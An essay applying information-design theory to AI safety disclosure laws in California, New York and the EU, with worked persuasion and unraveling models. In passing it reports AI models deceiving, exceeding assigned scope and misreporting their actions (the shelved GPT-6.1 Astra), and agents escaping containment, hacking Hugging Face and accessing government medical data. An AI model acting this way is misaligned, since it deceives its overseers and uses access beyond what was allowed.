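# Designing who sees what in AI safety disclosure regimes

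## How information design works, and who reads a safety report

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how people's behavior changes when someone else decides what they get to know. Kamenica (2019) compares it with two more familiar ways of changing behavior: altering what people gain from an action, and making the action easier to carry out. An information designer changes only what people know. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe a designer who commits to a way of sending messages to a group of people, who are then free to act on them in their own interest. Economists have used the theory to study school grades, traffic routing and bank stress tests. It applies to advanced AI because developers learn things about the safety of their systems that outsiders cannot observe.

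One such finding can be useful to many people, as a recent case shows. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized scope and one of honestly reporting the actions it had taken.

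A regulator who learns this can order further tests, look for the same fault in other companies' models, or block a release if the law allows it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, complained that no government body was in a position to make the release decision, and that OpenAI had apparently left Australian officials uninformed for weeks about an earlier incident in which its agents accessed government medical data. Rival developers can check their own models for the fault, or use a delayed release to get ahead. Jackson thought Anthropic might be tempted to exploit the delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were trailing, had large incentives to push past safety concerns. The public reacted too. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and there were signs that investors disliked the talk of safety problems.

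A developer can foresee most of these reactions, so they affect how hard it looks for faults and what it does when it finds one, well before any announcement. Safety effort is the costly work that lowers the chance of harm, such as testing, fixing and waiting. Whether publicity increases safety effort depends on which audience learns what.

### Disclosure rules and commitment

A disclosure rule, fixed in advance, assigns a message to each audience for each thing that a developer may find. Theorists also call it an information structure or a signal. Four forms matter most:

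- Full disclosure: everyone sees everything that the developer found. For Astra, that would mean the scores on both evaluations and the records behind them.
- Partial disclosure: an audience sees a coarser version, such as pass or fail.
- Aggregated disclosure: an audience sees totals or averages that do not identify a developer or an incident, such as the number of models that the whole industry held back in a year.
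- Confidential disclosure: a regulator or another named party sees the finding, while rivals and the public do not.

A single rule can combine them. A regulator might receive full scores, the public a pass or fail, and rivals only what the public gets. (Rivals read the newspapers, so in practice it is hard to tell the public something without telling them.)

OpenAI's statement about Astra looked like partial disclosure, but no rule fixed in advance produced it. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation, and the company confirmed it later that day. The case lacked commitment, which is the ability to keep to a disclosure rule after seeing what it would reveal. Most of the theory assumes commitment and a strict order of events: the designer announces the rule, the facts come out, the messages go to their audiences, and the audiences act. If the designer can rewrite the rule after seeing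 the facts, a reassuring message is much less convincing, because the audience suspects that it would have received the same message whatever the facts were.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call the assumption strong in *Bayesian Persuasion*, but list settings where it roughly holds. American law requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A rating agency can fix its scoring procedure for hospitals before it has any scores. The nearest counterpart for AI developers is a statute, and California, New York and the European Union have each written rules about what developers must report.

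Commitment can also be partial. In Frechette's (2017) experimental design, a sender chooses a reporting plan that the receiver can see, learns the color of a ball, and may then secretly revise the plan. The message comes from the original plan with a known probability. The sender is fully committed if that probability is one and not committed at all if it is zero. A developer with a published safety policy but no legal duty to follow it is presumably somewhere in between.

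### When more information helps and when it hurts

For one person deciding alone, better information never hurts on average. David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s, using a purely statistical definition of "better" in which one test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results reproduces the results of the other. Someone with the more informative test can always add the noise herself, so she can do at least as well as she would with the other test.

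A customer is deciding whether to adopt an AI system that is safe with probability 0.3. Adopting a safe system is worth 1 to her, adopting an unsafe one is worth -1, and staying away is worth 0. Without a test, she stays away. With a test that is right 80% of the time, safe systems that pass make up 24% of all cases and unsafe systems that pass make up 14%, so adopting only after a pass gives her 0.10 on average. A perfect test gives her 0.30.

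The guarantee disappears once several people react to the same information and to each other. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who trade claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units if one state of the world comes about (probability 0.6) and 80 units if the other does. Suppose one person alone learns that the better state is coming. She sells her claim on the 80 units, which only she knows to be worthless, and uses the proceeds to buy 133 more units in the state that will occur. Averaged over both possible forecasts, her expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if she speculates with her whole wealth. If everyone learns the forecast at once, prices jump, nobody can gain by trading, and they all consume what they would have consumed anyway. Utility stays at 9.54. A community that paid for the forecast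 would have wasted its money, even though each member would have paid a lot to be the only one who had it.

Free information can also do harm, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 units of corn only in a wet year and another harvests 100 only in a dry year, with both kinds of year equally likely. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the corn he receives, an agreement to split the harvest gives each a certain 50 units and a utility of about 7.1. If a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who is about to have a harvest will refuse. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 units or nothing, for an average utility of 5, and both would prefer that it not be published.

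In Hirshleifer's analysis, a public forecast does have social value when people can also change what they produce, because everyone shifts investment toward the state that is coming. A private forecast still has none. The informed person keeps investing for the state she knows will not occur, because she can sell the output in advance at the old, mistaken price. News of a fault in an AI model resembles the case with production when developers respond by repairing something. It is closer to pure exchange when customers and investors only move from one company to another.

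Bergemann and Morris explain why informing one reader differs from informing many. Extra information helps people fit their actions to the facts, but it also gives each of them more chances to depart from a course that would have served the group. With one decision-maker who shares the designer's aims, only the first effect applies, so the designer should reveal everything. With several, even a designer who wants only their joint benefit may do better by withholding something, because they will not act in their joint interest. Any argument for keeping information from rivals on safety grounds needs a reason like this.

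### The basic persuasion example

The standard example in information design, from Kamenica and Gentzkow, has a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. In an AI version with the same numbers, a system is safe with probability 0.3, and customers adopt it if they think it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. A testing body wants as many adoptions as possible, and it can choose the test but cannot lie about the result.

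With no test, nobody adopts. With full disclosure, customers adopt the safe systems and no others, which is 30% of the time. The testing body can do better with a lenient test, one that passes every safe system and also a share q of the unsafe ones. Customers who see a pass then work out a posterior, the probability that they assign to a fact after receiving a message:

posterior after a pass = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

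This stays at 0.5 or above as long as q is at most 3/7. When q is exactly 3/7, safe systems that pass make up 30% of all cases, and so do unsafe systems that pass. Customers therefore adopt 60% of the time, even though they know that only 30% of systems are safe and that the testing body designed the test to get this result.

The lenient test does not deceive customers. Their updated beliefs must average out to the original probability that a system is safe, and 0.6 × 0.5 plus 0.4 × 0 is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only limit that rational updating places on the designer. Within that limit, the testing body has chosen the best test for itself. Customers know that a system that fails is certainly unsafe, and a pass makes them just confident enough to be indifferent about staying away. Raising either probability of safety would mean passing fewer systems.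 Customers gain nothing overall from the test. With the payoffs used earlier, they gain 0.30 on the safe systems and lose 0.30 on the unsafe ones, which leaves them where they would be with no test.

The general solution can be shown on a graph of the testing body's payoff against the customers' posterior. The payoff is 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from there on. A string stretched over the top of the graph runs straight from the origin to the corner at 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, the best that any test can achieve. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, traces the technique to work by Aumann and Maschler on repeated games. Full disclosure is best for the designer if the payoff curve bends upward throughout, and disclosing nothing is best if it bends downward throughout.

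A designer has less influence when the decision-maker has other sources of information. Bergemann and Morris vary a similar example by giving the decision-maker a private clue about the truth. A clue that is right 60% of the time changes nothing, because it is too weak to alter her decision by itself. More accurate clues shrink the set of outcomes the designer can bring about, and a perfect clue leaves the designer no influence. In AI safety, one such source is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Jackson noted that on the day of the Astra announcement, the Institute published its own findings on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, including unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The more testing of this kind there is, the less a developer can gain from a vague report.

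### Adding safety effort

So far we have fixed the chance that a system is safe at 0.3 and asked only who believes what. A legislator cares more about raising that chance. *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) adds a party whose hidden effort determines the facts that the test reports on, which changes the conclusion about leniency.

Let the developer choose the probability p that its system turns out safe, at a cost of (5/3)p², and let it earn 1 if customers adopt. The test again passes every safe system and a share q of unsafe ones. If customers adopt after a pass, the developer's expected profit is

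p + (1 − p)q − (5/3)p²

A small increase in p raises the chance of adoption at the rate 1 − q, because an unsafe system would have passed with probability q anyway. The same increase raises costs at the rate (10/3)p. The developer stops raising p when the two rates are equal, at p = 0.3(1 − q).

Under full disclosure q is zero and p is 0.3, as in the basic example. Under the lenient test the return to safety is only 4/7, and p falls to about 0.17. Customers can work out that a system is now safe and passes about 17% of the time, and is unsafe and passes about 36% of the time. The posterior probability that a passing system is safe is therefore about 0.33, so customers stop adopting. Without adoption the developer has no reason to spend anything on safety, and the only equilibrium (a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone) has no effort and no adoption.

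Milder leniency avoids the collapse but still costs effort:

| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Probability of being safe | Posterior after a pass | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.79 | 34% |
| 28% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 43% (the 3/7 rule) | 0.17, then 0 once customers leave | 0.33 | none |

The developer would prefer the row with 28%, because it gets more adoptions for less work. A testing body that wants adoptions would also end up there if it wrote its rule after the developer had finished working, because leniency could no longer affect effort and the body would be tempted to pass as many systems as customers would tolerate. So besides making audiences believe the message, commitment stops the designer from becoming more lenient once the work is done.

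Boleslavsky and Kim give the example of a school that grades students for an employer. When skill is a matter of luck, the school can give a good grade to 3/7 of unskilled students. When students must decide whether to work, and working lowers their payoff by 1/5, the school can give a good grade to at most 1/3 of unskilled students, or all students will shirk. Placements fall from 60% to about 53%, and the employer, who gained nothing from the grades before, now benefits from them. Boleslavsky and Kim also prove that in any case with two possible facts, safe or unsafe, effort depends only on the gap between the expected rewards for a safe system and an unsafe one, and that only full disclosure makes this gap as wide as possible.

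With more than two levels of safety, the proof no longer holds, and in some cases full disclosure does not draw out the most effort. Another example from the same paper suggests that openness is not always the cautious choice. In it, letting the audience observe the effort itself, as well as the test result, lowers both the effort and the quality of the information the designer chooses to supply.

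In the two-level model, vagueness alone does not increase safety effort. Partial, aggregated or confidential disclosure can therefore beat full publicity only through effects the model leaves out, and four are plausible. Keeping a finding from rivals may prevent them from speeding up or cutting corners in response. People report more incidents when they do not expect the report to be used against them. A developer that must publish every result may choose to run fewer tests, and a weaker duty to publish could keep it willing to test. And when safety has many levels rather than two, a single pass mark can tie the whole reward to one improvement that the developer is able to make.

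### Unraveling

One difficulty for a partial-disclosure rule is that developers with good news may refuse to be vague. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a sender who has made no commitment and cannot lie, but can leave things out. They found that audiences treat silence as bad news, so everyone with better news than silence implies discloses it, a process called unraveling.

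Suppose five developers have audited safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and customers pay each one according to the score they expect it to have. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 publish their scores. The average among the silent developers then drops to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, and after that the one with 30. Only the developer with 10 remains silent, and customers can infer its score, so all five scores become known without a law requiring disclosure.

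The argument depends on several conditions, most of which are hard to meet in AI safety. Customers must be able to verify what a developer publishes. Publishing must do the developer little harm. If the harm is equivalent to losing 25 points, for example because the details help a competitor, the developers with scores of 90 and 70 still publish, but the other three stay silent. Customers must also know that the developer has a score to hide. Suppose that half of all developers have run no audit and that their systems are, on average, as safe as anyone's. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer is untested or hiding a low score, so they rate it at about 41, and developers with scores of 10 and 30 benefit from staying silent.

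Finally, the news must be either good for everyone who hears it or bad for everyone. A high score on a dangerous capability may impress customers, alarm a regulator and spur on a rival, in which case the process has no obvious "better news" to start from.

Where the conditions do hold, unraveling can replace commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the audience knows which test the sender chose, and the sender can conceal a result but not forge one, the outcomes are the same as if the sender had promised to report everything. Unraveling can also undermine a partial-disclosure rule. If customers pay more the surer they are of a system's safety, the developer of a safe system will want to publish the detailed results behind its pass, and a pass without them starts to look suspicious. A rule meant to let an audience see only pass or fail therefore has to prevent developers from volunteering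 more.

How much outsiders can learn from a test result depends on whether they can see how often the developer ran the test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) analyzes a sender who repeats a test in private and discloses only the most favorable result, and gives conditions under which this achieves everything that commitment would have achieved. In the adoption example, suppose every safe system passes the test and an unsafe system passes only 5.4% of the time. A customer who sees one reported pass and assumes the test was run once would put the chance of safety at 89%. But a developer who runs the test ten times and reports any pass will get an unsafe system through with probability 3/7, and a customer who knows about the ten runs would put the chance of safety at only 50%. AI evaluations are often inexpensive to rerun, so a disclosure rule that covers results but not the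 number of attempts still lets developers do this.

### Separate messages to several players

With more than one reader, a designer can send everyone the same public message or send each reader a private one. Bergemann and Morris work through a case with two firms that must each decide whether to invest, in a state that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose investing earns 0.4 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, and a government wants as much investment as possible. It recommends investing whenever the state is good, and in the bad state as often as the firms will still follow the recommendation. If each firm earns an extra 0.1 when the other also invests, a public message works better. In the bad state, it can get each firm to invest 56% of the time, compared with 50% for private messages that never tell both firms to invest at once. If each firm instead loses 0.1 when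 the other invests, as competitors might, private messages work better, at 30% compared with 27%, because a firm told to invest in the bad state does so alone and avoids that loss.

When people care a great deal about acting alike, a more precise public signal can reduce welfare, a result that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* includes in its survey. The usual explanation is that people rely too much on the shared message and too little on what they know independently.

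Private messages can also fail if their recipients share them. In the competitive case above, the government recommends investment to both firms in the good state and never to both in the bad one. If the two firms compared their messages, they would learn the state with certainty, and investment in the bad state would fall to zero. A regulator who wants to tell one developer something without its rival finding out would likewise need a legal or practical way to keep the two from sharing what they were told.

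## What AI laws in California, New York and the European Union send to whom

California, New York and the European Union have similar disclosure rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The public receives policies and summaries, while a government office receives incident reports and the more sensitive assessments in confidence. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and enforcement followed a year later. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

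### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

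Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions follow, when outsiders check the work, and how they manage models used only internally. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

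Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to send the full text to the state automatically.

The framework gives a voluntary safety policy some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The commitment is only partial, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 20 on a test of dangerous capability, and a new model scores 25. Going by the law's text alone, the developer could raise the limit to 30, release the model and explain the change three weeks later. Readers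 would have some warning, since the release report has to summarize the assessment and its result.

Developers send two kinds of document to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, and both stay confidential. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All developers above the computing threshold report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

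The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone is injured or killed as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

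Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, it must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require the Office to publish this report, but it does not exempt the report from public-records requests.

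Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not protect them if they go to the press. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and show the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. Employee reports to the state are also exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Attorney General must produce an annual report that aggregates them.

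Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer must report incidents but faces no penalty under this law if it doesn't.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, says she had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' published frameworks and release reports identical. The wording differs slightly, in that New York's law asks developers to describe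 their practices "in detail".

The laws differ more in what officials receive. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A developer needs that office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer sets the schedule itself. The New York office may share the incident reports and the summaries with other government bodies.

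California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. In that case, New York would still get a copy of each incident report, but California might get nothing.

New York's exemption from public-records requests covers the same two kinds of document, though it cites the wrong section for the internal-use assessments, apparently by mistake. The first annual aggregate report is due from January 1, 2028, and may include anything the office considers relevant to model safety. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act has no whistleblower provisions.

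### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts, gives the details. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, regulators assume that a developer who follows the Code is complying with the Act. Developers may also demonstrate compliance in other ways.

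A developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to redact. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable, include all evaluation results that bear on those risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also describe, in general terms, how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, information that rivals would want. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version.

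The duty to supply all relevant results makes it harder to run a test many times and report only the best run. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With five samples, a fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of showing up, and a fault that appears in 1% of runs has a 5% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 100 it would have a 63% chance of seeing the 1% fault.

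The public gets much less. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Independent evaluators can also publish findings. Under the Code, developers should give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their models, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

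A developer's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

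The table shows who receives what information under the three sets of rules. Rivals and the public share a column because none of the rules gives rivals more than the public gets.

| Information | Regulator | Other officials | Public and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | EU: full text. California and New York: published version | Published version | California and New York: text with redactions. EU: summary, where necessary |
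| Tests and risk assessments for a released model | EU: full Model Report. California and New York: published summary | Published summary | Summary, where necessary in the EU |
| Risks from internal use | California and New York: regular summaries. EU: use of the model described in the Model Report | New York: at the office's discretion | Nothing |
| Individual incidents | All three: confidential report | California and New York: at the regulator's discretion. EU: national authorities where applicable | Nothing |
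| Aggregated incidents | Compiled by the regulator in California and New York | Governor and legislature, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York | No duty to publish |
| Employee reports | California: Attorney General or a federal authority | California: at the Attorney General's discretion | No duty to publish |
| Development plans for the next six months | EU: general description | No routine access | Nothing |

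In all three places, the fullest reports depend on whether a developer releases the model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it owed no release report in California and no Model Report in Europe. If it had been using the model internally and had assessed that use for catastrophic risk, it would have sent a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. Otherwise, these rules gave officials no information beyond what the press reported.

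### Why so much is confidential

Proposals to send different information to different audiences are older than these laws. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that only governments should learn about a developer's current and upcoming training runs. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contributed information of their own. They wanted developers to learn from one another's failures without revealing commercial plans. They admitted that the two categories of information overlap, since a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability.

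The laws kept the confidential channel to government but did not create one between developers. The EU comes closest, because developers that sign the Code must take account of risk information the AI Office sends them. The Office could presumably pass on a warning this way without naming its source.

California's constitution requires a stated reason for limiting public access to official documents, so the Legislature had to justify exempting these reports from public disclosure. It said that releasing details from the reports might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This reason is convincing for an unfixed security hole but weaker for one that the developer fixed two years ago, and the exemption has no expiry date. The Legislature did not argue that confidentiality makes developers report more or take more care. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from aviation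 and nuclear power.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two further reasons not to rely on public disclosure: many details of a developer's safety work are legitimately secret, and outsiders would often need expert help to interpret them. They also oppose letting companies check their own work, because readers of public information usually can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. They propose that independent auditors examine the confidential material, publish a summary, and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

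Critics of SB 53 thought it kept too much hidden or required too little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and removed safety and liability provisions. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), reported that late amendments had also narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter also considered existing legal protections for employees too limited, and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel with anonymous communication and options for public disclosure.

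### The first year in California

There is no public count of the incident reports that California has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where developers file reports, describes what to submit but gives no figures. The first official numbers should come with the aggregate report in 2027.

A 2026 incident showed publicly where the reporting threshold lies. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting it. Under the law, an unsupervised cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, and most of the other categories of reportable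 incident require an injury or a death.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act uses the same definition. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so an attack like this one would probably have to be reported under it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California had been wrong to choose the narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

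Newsom then changed direction and in September ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18 and cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations include wider incident reporting, state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Because these are only recommendations, the reporting threshold in SB 53 stays the same until the Legislature changes it.

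Federal action could still displace the state rules. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not itself override any state law, which would take a court or Congress. SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it, but in November 2026 the California governor's office still treated it as in force and complained that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight of its own.

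### Can the regulator read the reports and act on them?

Senator Scott Wiener (2025) described SB 53 as an application of "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to put the law into practice, explains the phrase to mean that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. If a report is confidential, the government may be the only outsider able to check it. A confidential report can work as well as a public one only if the official who receives it reads it, understands it and can act on it.

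The earlier example of a developer choosing how safe to make its system shows how much depends on this. The developer chose the probability p that its system would be safe, at a cost of (5/3)p², and earned 1 if customers adopted it. Suppose that customers now see only whether the system is on sale, and that a regulator who learns of an unsafe system in confidence stops it with probability s. The developer's expected profit is

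p + (1 − p)(1 − s) − (5/3)p²

and it chooses p = 0.3s. If the regulator always acts, p is 0.30, the same as under full disclosure. If the regulator reads 90% of reports in time, recognizes the danger in 80% of those, and can stop the release in half of the remaining cases, s is 0.36 and p falls to about 0.11. A regulator who misses an unsafe system has the same effect as a test that passes it. Customers who understood all this would stop buying unless the regulator caught at least 72% of unsafe systems, because below that level a system on sale would be more likely unsafe than safe.

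Kolt and colleagues listed four qualities that a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services is weakest on legal authority. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports, but does not let it order a test, inspect a developer or halt a model. The Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to file a required report, making a misleading statement or violating its own framework. A developer that follows its framework and reports a danger truthfully and on time has not violated SB 53, however serious the danger. In that case, the Office can alert other officials, who may have powers under another law.

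Even where the Attorney General can act, the fine is small. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to a developer, releasing an unsafe model would violate the developer's framework, and the state always detects the violation and collects the maximum fine of $1 million for it. In the example, this means s is 0.01, which gives a p of 0.003. Multiple violations would raise the fine, and bad publicity from a lawsuit might cost the developer more than the fine itself.

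SB 53 sets no staffing level or budget for reading the reports. One small sign that the Office is acquiring expertise is that Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford, now works there. *Trust but Verify* treats the sorting of incident information as a choice California still has to make, and recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. According to a previous California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill had the Attorney General running the incident reporting system. Developers might be more candid with an emergency agency than with a prosecutor, although the agency is free to pass on what it learns.

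New York's office should have steadier resources. Large developers must pay its operating costs in proportional shares, so a developer can't punish the office by withholding money. The office can also write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists rulemaking among the act's main features. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement on file, but the act contains no power to stop a model because it is dangerous. Nobody can say yet how well the office works, because its duties haven't begun.

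The AI Office in Brussels has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the enforcement date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

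The AI Office was short of staff, at least when the Code appeared in July 2025. The experts who chaired the drafting praised the people it had hired, but wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They said urgent deadlines kept the existing staff so busy that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had recruited leading technical experts but had no regulation to enforce.

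The number of staff the EU needs depends on how many models it covers. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have to report, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Suppose three experts need a month to read one Model Report carefully. If ten developers each sent four reports or updates a year, reading them would take ten people working full time. Reading 400 a year would take 100 people, which is the entire safety unit that the chairs had asked for, and would leave nobody to investigate incidents or test models.

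Auditors could take over some of the reading. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditing would not rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise. In 2026, California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Auditors would still need deep access to confidential material, and somebody would have to act on their findings. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think nobody can yet provide the highest two, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the developer.

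### Aggregates from a handful of developers

California's annual report is meant to inform lawmakers about incidents without exposing the developers that reported them. This is difficult when so few developers report. Suppose five developers are equally likely to have had an incident, and the report lists one incident. An outsider would see a 20% chance that each developer had it. A developer that had no incident can rule itself out, so it would see a 25% chance for each of the other four.

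Any detail narrows the possibilities further. If the report adds that the incident involved internal use of a coding agent, and only two of the five developers use one, outsiders have a 50% chance of guessing which developer it was, and the one that had no incident knows it was the other. New York will make it easier to identify the initial candidates by publishing a list of the large developers that have filed with its office, which are roughly the developers a report could be about.

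The developers with nothing to report may reveal who filed the report, because once it appears, each of them gains by announcing that the incident was not its own. SB 53 doesn't forbid such announcements, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes them more believable. After four of the five developers deny involvement, everyone can identify the fifth by its silence. This is unraveling again, and it works better here than in most cases because customers know that exactly one of the five has something to hide. To prevent it, a rule would have to stop developers from disclosing that they had filed no reports, which would seem to conflict with the purpose of a transparency law.

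If the anonymity holds, the report gives each developer little reason to be careful. When customers can't tell which of five developers had the incident, they blame all five equally, so the one responsible bears only a fifth of the blame and the four careful developers bear the rest. In the earlier example, this cuts the developer's reward for being safe from 1 to 0.2, and the probability of a safe system from 0.30 to 0.06. Lawmakers still learn that incidents happen, which may be enough to justify changing the law, but the aggregate alone can't replace pressure from a regulator who knows which developers had them.

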